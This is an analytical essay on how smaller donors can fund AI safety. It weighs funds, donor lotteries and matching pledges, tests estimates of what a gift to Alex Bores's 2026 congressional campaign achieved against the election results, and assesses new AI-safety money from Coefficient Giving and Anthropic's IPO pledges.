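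Donors who give through funds can still support small and early grants, since funds such as EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund exist to make them. How fast a fund makes grants depends on its staff. Longview says its Emerging Challenges Fund can act within days, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as a multi-donor fund built to fill urgent gaps. But EA Funds has admitted that some applicants waited too long when it was short of staff, and it has warned applicants to the Transformative AI Fund to expect slower answers in the first few months.

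A donor's knowledge about a particular colleague is lost unless the donor passes it on. A commenter on the forum post *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* worried that pooling would discourage donors from acting on such knowledge. If a donor has an unusual idea that probably nobody else would fund, the commenter would rather they investigate it and support it directly than enter a lottery or give to EA Funds.

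### Gifts that need no niche

Some people who work for the largest funder think donors worry too much about finding a niche. In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team published *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* in a personal capacity. The post disputes what it calls a semi-popular belief that gifts in this field merely displace major donors' money. Several senior colleagues had argued with the author about it.

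Much of the argument still depends on niches for individual donors: work that is better off without a dominant funder, work that large funders can't find or assess in time, political donations that are capped by law, and subjects that large funders no longer support. The list is close to Kaufman's, but the author adds that donors can support much of this work through funds, without finding each opportunity themselves.

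The author suggests Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, as a quick, fairly safe and tax-deductible choice. Open Philanthropy already funded Epoch, but Epoch's founder had said that additional small donations would pay for more short reports and data analyses. If the large grants would not have covered that work, a donor could make a difference without special access or independence.

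The author, a professional grantmaker, thought ordinary gifts were worthwhile but expected to do better by funding projects that large funders couldn't. The author had come across enough very good projects that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support quickly enough, to start saving for a five-figure gift. If the author had needed to give the money that year, it would probably have gone to political campaigns or committees.

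Coefficient's October 2025 appeal for more funders has a similar structure. Most of its reasons concern grants that Good Ventures won't make, groups that need several funders, and mistakes that others can correct. Only the last reason, that the whole field has too little money for the risks it addresses, applies to every donor. Coefficient estimated that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

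That ratio is weak evidence, because comparing totals doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve, and Coefficient's AI spending has since risen sharply. Coefficient's staff shortage, described in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, is better evidence, because it can leave good projects short of money even in the areas Coefficient likes best.

If such gaps are common, displacement is low even for ordinary recipients, and a dollar given to a group as good as the large funder's next-best grant does about as much good as a dollar from the large funder. Donors would then not need a niche to do good, though finding one would let them do more. But abundant opportunities also strengthen the case for funds, because a fund's next grant will be good too and the donor saves the 40 hours.

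### Matching pledges and shared grants

Donors who want to choose for themselves can still use much of a large funder's research. The easiest way is to give to a group that has an unclaimed matching pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose evaluators have already assessed the group. SFF says many groups chose to receive some of their money as matching pledges because doing so improved their evaluations.

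The programme continued in 2026, and SFF gives a 2-to-1 match as an example. If the match would otherwise go unclaimed, a dollar from the donor brings the group $3, including $2 that Tallinn would otherwise have used elsewhere. In the earlier formula, d is −2 and the yield is 3v − 2u. With u = 1, a decent group with v = 1.2 yields 1.6, compared with 1.2 for an unmatched gift. If other donors would have claimed the whole match anyway, the yield is also 1.2.

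Lightcone Commons brings donors and large funders together more directly. Each funder ranks projects, or ranks evaluators and follows their choices, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Funders can see almost all the evaluations before committing money. The platform asks new funders to be reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, which excludes the donor with $20,000.

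Suppose a donor with $50,000 and a funder with $5 million both want a project to receive $100,000. When the platform splits the cost, the smaller donor pays about $990 and the larger funder pays the rest. The project gets no more than it would have got from the larger funder alone, and that funder has $990 more to spend further down its list. Small donors on the platform therefore add to a project's budget only when the large funders don't want to fund it or want to give it less. Otherwise, the small donors are in effect paying for the grants at the bottom of the large funders' lists.

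### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery lowers the cost of research relative to the amount donated by making one person responsible for a much larger sum. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* explains that each donor pays into a pot and has a chance, proportional to their contribution, of directing all of it. Someone who put $20,000 into a $200,000 pot would have a 10% chance of winning. On average they would still direct $20,000, but they would do the research only if they won. Forty hours of research at $200 an hour would then cost 4% of the money instead of 40%.

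Kaufman's first objection was that the family wouldn't have wanted to take time away from their jobs for grantmaking even if they won. The second was that the winner has less freedom than in theory, because the organisation that runs the lottery has to approve the grants. It may refuse to pay an individual, invest in a company or back something that could embarrass it, and these are often the grants that an independent donor is best placed to make. The winner also can't give to political candidates, because the pot belongs to a charity.

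The lottery also drew few donors. The January 2025 draw had a $200,000 pot, but only 21 donors entered, contributing $108,577.65 in total, Giving What We Can reported. It was the last draw the organisation ran. In April 2025 it dropped the lottery and nine other projects to concentrate on its giving pledge, according to *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). It had held 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, and was in early talks about handing the scheme to EA Funds or the Centre for Effective Altruism. When a forum user asked about a lottery for the end of 2025, another suggested that donors organise one themselves, as they had the first time.

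### Advice for smaller donors

Rich donors can have advisers research grants for them. In an October 2025 appeal, Coefficient invited people who give at least $250,000 a year to ask for a portfolio of AI safety grants suited to their preferences. It was already advising more than 20 individuals, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the advice is free. Longview encourages anyone contributing more than $100,000 to get in touch. Jack Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, an independent adviser whose major donors increasingly come from technology and AI.

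Kaufman was asking for something similar for people who give $20,000 to $100,000 a year. He foresaw that these donors might expect custom research without realising how much it costs. One person replied that SoGive, a charity analysis group, had tried to serve such donors and changed course, apparently because too few were interested or willing to pay.

Aaron Gertler, who had been a part-time adviser to a family foundation giving about $500,000 a year, also replied. He thought one full-time adviser could handle 10 to 20 clients of the size Kaufman had in mind. If the adviser costs $100,000 a year, twenty clients who each give $100,000 would spend 5% of their giving on advice, about what Lightcone Commons charges. Ten clients who each give $20,000 would spend half.

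The gap has narrowed since then. Rethink Priorities is piloting personalised donation advice, and in January 2026 a donor who had just spoken to its staff recommended it to others on Kaufman's thread. It also runs a donor-advised fund with the charity Charityvest. The fund draws on Rethink Priorities' research, but each donor has a separate account and decides where the money goes. Both services seem aimed mainly at people still choosing between causes, whereas a donor who has already settled on AI safety needs someone to compare particular projects. The donor-advised fund also can't give to political candidates.

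That donor's practical choices are Mowshowitz's guide, the public proposals on Manifund, or a knowledgeable friend. Nuño Sempere, who had done research for someone giving about $200,000 a year, suggested another option on Kaufman's thread, in which three to ten donors together hire a researcher for a month to answer their most pressing questions. If this cost $10,000, ten people giving $100,000 each would spend 1% of their giving budget on it, while three people giving $20,000 each would spend 17%. The donors would still make their own gifts, so the researcher could look at candidates as well as charities.

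## Do gifts to candidates achieve what donors estimated?

A donor choosing between a candidate and a charity has to estimate what a campaign gift achieves. Neyman published an unusually detailed estimate on October 20, 2025, the day Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The primary took place eight months later, so some of Neyman's inputs can now be compared with what happened.

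### The cost of a percentage point

The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the primary will almost certainly win the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance and the favourite, Micah Lasher, 50–60%. Lasher, another state legislator, had worked for both the governor and the retiring congressman.

A gift changes the winner only if Bores would otherwise have lost narrowly. To estimate how likely that was, Neyman simulated the primary many times, with Lasher averaging 35% of the vote and Bores 25%. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulations. With turnout of about 90,000, that implied a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.

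Neyman then guessed that each additional vote would cost the campaign $300. He started from $100, a figure he had pieced together from experts' casual remarks and his own sense of primaries, and tripled it because New York is expensive and he expected the race to be well funded. At that price, 1,000 more votes would cost $300,000 and add 1.6 percentage points to Bores's chances, which works out to $187,500 per point.

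He counted a dollar given in 2025 as worth two given in 2026, because early money helps a candidate win endorsements. He raised that to two and a half for a dollar given on launch day, since campaigns announce their first-day totals. A rival, Erik Bottcher, had just got good headlines for raising $683,000 on his first day.

The other adjustment was a 10% discount for provoking the opposition. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that the AI industry's new super PAC would attack Bores however little he raised. If it did, an extra $1 million for Bores might lead it to spend $300,000 more. The extra $1 million would also raise the chance that the super PAC got involved at all by 5 percentage points, and getting involved would mean spending about $2 million. Neyman valued a super PAC's dollar at a quarter of an early campaign dollar, so the two effects offset 6% and 2.5% of the gift's value.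 He rounded the total up to 10%.

| Step | Launch day | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 votes at $300 each, for 1.6 points | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| After the bonus for early money | $75,000 | $94,000 |
| After the 10% discount | $83,000 | $104,000 |
| Neyman's rounded figure for one point | $85,000 | $105,000 |

In general, a gift of G dollars raises the chance of winning by

ΔP = (G / c) × (q / 1,000) × m × (1 − s)

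Here c is the cost of a vote, q is the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, m is the bonus for early money and s is the share lost to provoked opposition. For the legal maximum of $7,000, given on launch day, the result is 0.084 percentage points, or about a 1 in 1,200 chance of deciding who went to Congress.

### What a seat would be worth

Neyman multiplied four more guesses to estimate how much a seat in Congress for Bores would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He thought the risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government's decisions about AI were generally wise than if they were generally unwise. He thought Congress accounted for perhaps 10% of the importance of those decisions, and that having Bores there might make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result because he thought about half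 of Bores's expected influence would come in other ways, for example as a senator or cabinet member (he gave each a 4% chance).

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

On these figures, the $7,000 gift lowers the risk by about 1 in 6 million. One commenter calculated that this works out to $4–5 million for each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduced. The commenter considered that a very good price, having seen $100 million suggested as the threshold for a good bet.

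The 2% is the hardest of these guesses to check. If Bores would have made Congress only 0.2% better, and his later career were worth correspondingly less, the gift would do a tenth as much good. Neyman also made a more concrete forecast, that electing Bores would bring technical safety research on the order of $50 million a year in federal money, which is the expected value of a 5% chance each year of a $1 billion item in a spending bill.

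Even whether a gift helps or harms depends on what the donor wants from Congress. Another commenter wanted governments to ban developing the most advanced AI until someone works out how to make it safe. After reading Bores's posts in favour of innovation, this commenter feared that he might resist such a ban more firmly than the average Democrat would. The posts matter much less for a donor who thinks weaker rules are the realistic goal.

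In December 2025, Neyman estimated that a gift to Bores's campaign that month did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, he put the ratio at about 10.

The two ratios differ because Neyman cares a lot about what happens if there is no takeover. He put the chance of no takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future would then go extremely well at only 20%. On those numbers, raising the second probability by one percentage point is worth nearly four times as much as raising the first by one point. He thought a competent and honest member of Congress would particularly help with the second. His short post giving the ratios included no calculation for the charities, so readers could not check that half of the comparison.

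### The price of a vote

Michael Dickens, who writes about how to choose donations, rebuilt the first half of Neyman's model, up to the election result, and replaced most of the single guesses with ranges. For gifts made after launch day in 2025, the middle half of his results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. Neyman's equivalent range was roughly $49,000 to $210,000.

Dickens kept the model's structure and agreed with most of the inputs, so his work checks the arithmetic and Neyman's confidence more than it provides independent evidence. He thought the 10% discount was too low but had no better figure. The cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. After 15 minutes with the research, Dickens found $300 per vote reasonable, but the top of his middle range was ten times the bottom. He thought another five to ten hours of work would narrow that range.

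Most of the good research concerns general elections, where the results are discouraging for donors. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on whether contact from campaigns changes how people vote. Its best estimate of the average effect was zero. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, and found that extra spending had very little effect. Comparing the same candidates removes much of the usual problem that strong candidates both raise more money and win more votes.

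Television advertising may do more for candidates whom voters know less well. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets, among other methods. It found that advertising moved votes, and many more of them in lower-profile races than in presidential ones.

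Primaries should be cheaper to influence, because the candidates share a party and voters can't choose by party label. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, although they had far fewer experiments to go on than for general elections. A reply under Neyman's October post gives a guess of $2,500 per vote in a close general election, which is 25 times his starting figure for a primary. The research supports a lower cost in primaries much better than it supports a 25-fold difference.

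The bonus for early money has even less evidence behind it. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly varied when and where a campaign's television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). Money spent on advertising eight months before a primary would therefore be mostly wasted. Any bonus for an early gift has to come from endorsements, discouraged rivals or money saved for later, none of which these studies measure. Neyman took his multiplier from political operatives, who told him that early money was worth two to four times as much. He chose the lower end because they have a reason to exaggerate the urgency.

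### The April revision

Two months before the primary, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% but sharply lowered his estimate of a gift's effect (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). He expected $3,500 to gain Bores about five votes, down from the roughly 12 implied by his October figures. Five votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, so raising it by a full point would cost nearly $350,000, about four times the launch-day figure.

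Neyman gave three reasons. The campaign would file no more quarterly fundraising reports before the primary, so the bonus for early money was gone, as he had expected. The race had stayed close, which made a gift about 1.5 times as valuable. But Bores and outside groups were spending more than he had expected, and he had become slightly more doubtful about campaign spending in general, which together divided the value of a gift by about 2.5. Applying the last two changes and the 10% discount to the original $187,500 gives $347,000.

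Neyman still thought no other available gift was nearly as good. He had raised his estimate of a victory's value because the attacks had made Bores a nationally known voice on AI. But if a December gift was 25 times as good as a gift to a charity, the higher cost alone would make an April gift only about 7.5 times as good. For a donor who cared only about takeover, the ratio would fall from 10 to 3.

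Tax narrows the gap further, unless Neyman already allowed for it. For a donor selling shares that have risen a lot in value, the 2.2-fold tax advantage of giving to charity reduces the ratio from 3 to a little under 1.4, a gap well within the error of any of these guesses.

By then, some people could do more for Bores by giving time than by giving money. Neyman guessed that campaign volunteers won a vote for every five to ten hours of calling or knocking on doors, and that someone who talked to acquaintances in the district might win one an hour. At $700 a vote, an hour of those conversations would be worth as much as a $700 donation.

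### The primary

Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs that favour AI regulation had spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind Lasher. Outside money for and against Bores was therefore about equal, at $19 million and $18 million.

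The loss alone is weak evidence about the estimate, because Neyman had expected Bores to lose. A donor who had thought Bores's chance of winning was equally likely to be 30% or 10% should still believe, after the loss, that there is about a 44% probability it was 30%.

If turnout was near the 90,000 of recent primaries, the four-point margin was about 3,600 votes. That is small enough to support Neyman's view that a narrow loss was a real possibility, but far too large for one donor to close. At his April price of $700 per vote, closing it would have cost $2.5 million, or the maximum primary donation from another 720 people.

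Gifts from AI companies' employees would not have been enough either. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by the end of March 2026. At $300 a vote, that amounts to 620 votes, or 1,550 if all of it had earned the launch-day bonus. By Neyman's figures, these gifts raised Bores's chance of winning by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

Spending by outside groups tests the 10% discount. Leading the Future spent four times the $2 million that Neyman had assumed. If drawing it into the race cost $8 million, the discount rises from 8.5% to 16%. If its response to each extra $1 million for Bores was also four times as large, the discount rises to 34%. Even then, a launch-day point costs about $114,000 instead of $85,000. The rise in the price of a vote from $300 to $700 matters far more, and heavy outside spending was one of its main causes.

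It is also unclear how much of the attack the gifts provoked. Leading the Future made Bores its top target in November, a few weeks after his launch. It had a strong reason to do so however much he raised, because he had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to have safety plans. Neyman thought the group mainly wanted to make an example of an underdog, so that it could take credit when he lost.

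Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Neyman also thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances. Both men wanted Bores to win, and a little-known candidate's support usually grows over a campaign, so his rise in the polls is weak evidence that the attacks helped him.

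There is better evidence that the attack brought in money supporting Bores. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who pledged about $3.5 million on Bores's behalf, said threats to make examples of candidates led directly to his decision. If a donation had helped provoke Leading the Future, it might therefore have brought Bores more support than opposition, so a donor can't safely assume even that the discount is positive.

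Lasher's position on AI is a bigger problem for the estimate, because he co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised after winning to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Brad Carson told Brown and colleagues "We win either way" before the vote, when the group he runs, Public First, had already spent more than $6 million to help Bores.

The value of a gift to Bores depends on how much more he would have done for AI safety in the seat than Lasher. Neyman named Lasher as the favourite in October but did not subtract Lasher's likely contribution from the estimate. If Lasher does half as much as Bores would have done, a gift to Bores was worth half of Neyman's estimate. Bores's supporters could reply that few of the many legislators who vote for good bills make them a priority. Bores had used a great deal of political capital to get the RAISE Act to a vote, and he has a master's degree in computer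 science. Still, the same donation would have been worth more in a race where the likely winner opposed AI regulation.

### An earlier loss

People worried about catastrophic risks had tried to elect one of their own before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th district and campaigned on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent more than $10 million to support him. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, and Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%.

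Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes. Even if the super PAC won him all of them, it paid more than $750 per vote. That figure is an average and covers only outside advertising, which costs more than a campaign's own, so it is consistent with hard money costing $300 per vote. But it is a reason not to apply the $100 rule of thumb to a race that already has millions of dollars in it.

Flynn had never held office, while Bores had passed a well-known law and had support from colleagues and unions. Bores came much closer to winning, which fits the idea that money works best for candidates who already have other strengths. But the two races differed in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much of the gap was due to experience.

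### Where employees' money went

Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's main AI safety bills, were the two largest recipients of Anthropic employees' donations. Transformer counted more than $110,000 for Wiener by the end of March, when he and Bores had received about a third of the $880,000 that Anthropic employees had given. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations totaling more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed to work on AI safety.

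The three biggest donors at Anthropic gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, nearly a third of the total, while the median donor gave $6,500. Since each donor can give only $7,000 to a candidate, the largest donor must have supported at least 20 candidates or committees. Neyman thought opportunities as good as Bores and Wiener came up very rarely, so when someone gives to that many, the later gifts probably do less good than the first. In October he estimated that the other candidates he knew of were two to ten times worse than Bores.

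### The November results

The general election on November 3 produced far more wins and losses to count. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the election cycle by November 6, according to *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The final reports may raise both totals.

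| Group | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Stricter AI rules, with allies in both parties | Reportedly won 10 of 17 congressional races |
| Leading the Future network | One national law in place of state rules | Lost all three competitive general-election races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat of candidates friendly to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
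| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat of candidates friendly to the AI industry | All five general-election targets lost |

Gage warns that the effect of the money spent for and against AI regulation is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Money for regulation appeared to do very well in the general election and the industry's money badly, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans. Leading the Future's largest bet of the general election, which failed, was on a Republican, Darline Graham, for a Senate seat in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

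Public First's results show the wave, because party explains them better than positions on AI do. The network backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, but in the races Gage lists, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

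Groups can also raise their win rates by choosing easy races. A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, reported wins in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost.

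A donor who backs 20 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, can expect 19 wins without changing any result. A donor who raises ten underdogs' chances from 10% to 15% adds half a seat on average, though eight or nine of them will probably lose. The second donor did far more despite having a much worse record. A useful measure would start from each candidate's chance of winning without the money, but nobody observes that chance.

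The effect of even large gifts would be hard to detect from election results. If hard money raised a candidate's chance of winning from 30% to 32%, a researcher would need thousands of similar races, with donors choosing at random whom to support, to detect the difference. Researchers can better test the separate inputs to donors' estimates, such as how many votes a campaign's advertising wins and how often primaries are very close.

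The November results are also a poor test of AI money because so little of it went to close general-election races. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to such races. The two largest networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

The results also don't show how much voters cared about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more voters gave that answer about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional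 results. A shift in public opinion is another reason a friendly candidate might have won without a donor's gift.

### Scott Wiener

Wiener won his race for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. When he announced his campaign, two days after Bores, Neyman estimated that a gift to him was about 75% as good as a gift to Bores had been on the day Bores launched. The estimate was lower mainly because Pelosi had not yet said whether she would retire, and Neyman thought there was a 60% chance that she would. He considered the two gifts almost equally good otherwise. Pelosi announced her retirement soon afterwards.

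In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance regardless of party. In preliminary June results, Wiener had 41% of the vote, Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, had about 29%, and Saikat Chakrabarti had nearly 15% (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Wiener beat Chan in November. With a 12-point lead in the primary, he would probably have advanced without the employees' $110,000, although early gifts may have helped build that lead.

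Someone who gave $7,000 to each man therefore backed one winner and one loser, and almost certainly changed neither result. Neyman's figures predict this lack of effect for nearly every donor. The case for such gifts is that, in rare races, many of them together change who wins.

Wiener's victory does allow a test of the second half of the argument, about what one committed member of Congress can achieve. He takes office on January 3, 2027, with a longer record of AI legislation than Bores had. Observers can check whether his first term brings the gains in legislation and research money that Neyman had forecast from Bores. Wiener's presence also changes the value of electing another member who puts AI safety first. That member could add less if Wiener is already doing most of what can be done, or more if he needs an ally to pass his bills.

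## How much of the gap has new money filled?

New donors affect how much an individual donor can add. Since 2024, Coefficient Giving has more than tripled its technical AI safety grants, which has already closed some gaps. Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its employees rich, but so far they have promised enormous sums and made few grants.

### Coefficient's own growth

Coefficient Giving raised its technical AI safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its team published a detailed list of research it wanted to support, and Coefficient changed how it approved those grants so that the team could work faster. A donor who saw the promise of such research in 2024 was ahead of the largest funder. Coefficient committed a further $352 million to AI work in August 2026, and that advantage has now mostly gone. Coefficient has probably already considered any well-known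 technical research group that a donor might support.

Small projects have gained less. The 2025 total covered more than 200 grants, so the average was a little under $800,000. Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals describes typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. In the 2025 letter, Berger wrote that staff had to choose between giving more to existing grantees and helping to start organisations that could absorb large sums. Both options take up scarce grantmaker time, and neither would naturally lead to more $5,000 grants.

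Large funders sometimes find projects early. In 2019, Open Philanthropy first funded the programme that became MATS, granting $250,000 to what was then a side project run by students. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes and to shorten investigations of lower-risk grants. If that frees enough time, it may make more of the kinds of grants now left to small donors.

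Macrostrategy researchers now have more places to work, and at least some prospect of support from a large funder. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of Coefficient's longest-serving researchers on big-picture AI questions, left in 2025. Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that organisations such as Forethought and METR could now house this work, and said Coefficient could support some of it.

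It is less clear how much Coefficient's work with other donors has done for AI safety. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten, and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes. When Transformer asked about this work in early 2026 for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient cited more than $300 million raised over several years for global health and wellbeing.

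Transformer names three other organisations that advise large donors and could handle much of the new AI safety money: Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. The OpenAI Foundation is a far larger potential funder. It holds about 26% of OpenAI, a stake that AI Coachella Valley (2026) values at roughly $220 billion, based on a funding round in March. The value of the stake is a poor guide to how much the foundation will spend on AI safety, or when.

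### Anthropic's money on paper and in hand

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its employees received little cash from the sale. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, while existing shareholders who sold received only about $2 billion. Most employees instead gained a market price for their shares and a date after which they can sell them.

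*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised to give away. The table values all the promised shares at $87.64, their closing price on November 23.

| Money | Amount | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | A statement of intent that the founders can revoke |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares held by a company that Anthropic owns, with no timetable for grants |
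| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | Also in shares |
| Work on AI and jobs, a fellowship programme and Bay Area charities | $400 million | Promised in cash terms; the first $500,000 for Bay Area charities has gone out |
| Public First Action | $40 million | Given in 2026, for policy work |

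Headline figures for the founders' pledge can mean little, because its estimated value rose sharply between January and November while the promise stayed the same. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion together. Transformer's estimate in March was $37.8 billion, and at the offer price in November the pledges were worth $112 billion.

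Excluding the founders' pledge, the shares in the table were worth $136 billion at the offer price and about $156 billion at $95 a share, near where the stock traded early on the first day. By December 4, when Fortune reported that the stock was about 45% above the offer price, they were worth nearly $200 billion. Charities could not spend any of that increase, and the shares could lose value just as fast.

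The Public Benefit Fund is the largest sum that founders and employees no longer control, but it may not do much for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups as possible uses, and singles out workers affected by AI. It says the company keeps safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value. The fund could still support outside researchers, but Anthropic has given them no particular reason to plan on it.

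Anthropic's employees are the more likely source of new money, and about half of them take part in its share donation programme. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Based on the estimated totals, the average match is about 2.3 to 1. It isn't clear how much of this is already in donor-advised funds.

Most of the new money is in Anthropic shares that can't be sold yet. A lock-up stops most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, until about May 17, 2027. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, although they may be able to sell some shares at around the same time as everyone else. Some employees already had cash from a tender offer in February 2026, which let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

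The end of the lock-up won't necessarily bring a wave of grants, because donor-advised funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Adam Nash says AI workers "are giving now" in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), but he has an interest in saying so because he runs Daffy, which provides these funds to Anthropic employees. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier tech donors, but thinks few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

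If employees and the match together distributed $70 billion evenly over 20 years, and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $350 million a year, about as much as Coefficient committed to it in 2025. A 30% share would be roughly the size of Coefficient's whole AI programme in 2026. Nobody outside the company can say which share is closer to the truth. Many of these donors may follow GiveWell's recommendations, which mostly concern global health, and animal charities are hoping for a share too.

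### Giving before the money arrives

Kaufman concluded from this in December 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars are worth more before that money arrives.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good, a dollar given when the budget is $1 billion does twice as much good as one given when it is $2 billion. A donor who waits until the budget has doubled would therefore have to double their money to break even. Early gifts can do even more if they let a group hire the managers and build the systems it needs to use a larger grant well. Pollard describes charities outside AI preparing in this way. For example, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply many more households with mobile phones.

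Waiting makes more sense for a donor who expects to find better projects later, or who thinks most of the new money will go elsewhere. Whether to wait also depends on who can spend the money. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If new donors all turn to the same few advisers, the shortage of grantmakers described earlier could get worse. Small projects would then be no easier to fund in 2028 than in 2024, even with several times as much money in the field.

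### Why hard money may stay scarce

The new wealth is mostly in forms, such as donor-advised funds, that can give to charities but not to candidates. The Public Benefit Fund is an ordinary company owned by Anthropic, so tax law restricts it less, but Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

Matching makes the imbalance worse. With the tax rates assumed earlier, an employee who gave up $3,500 could provide either $3,500 to a candidate or $7,778 in shares to a charity. A 1-for-1 match raises the charity's total to about $15,600, and a 3-for-1 match raises it to about $31,100. For the campaign to be the better choice, a dollar it receives would have to do more than 4.4 times as much good as a dollar the charity receives with the 1-for-1 match, or 8.9 times as much with the 3-for-1 match.

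Neyman's ratio of 25 for a December gift to Bores exceeds even the higher threshold. The ratio of 10, for donors who care only about AI takeover, barely exceeds it, and the 7.5 implied by the April revision falls below it. An employee with unpledged shares and a generous match could therefore accept most of Neyman's reasoning and still give to charity, while someone with the same views but no match would give to the candidate.

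However, each gift to a candidate is capped. Giving $7,000 to each of 20 candidates costs $140,000, which is small enough that someone with several million dollars in stock doesn't really have to choose between candidates and charities. The effort of choosing candidates, the public record of donations and, for some, immigration status are more likely to limit these employees' political giving.

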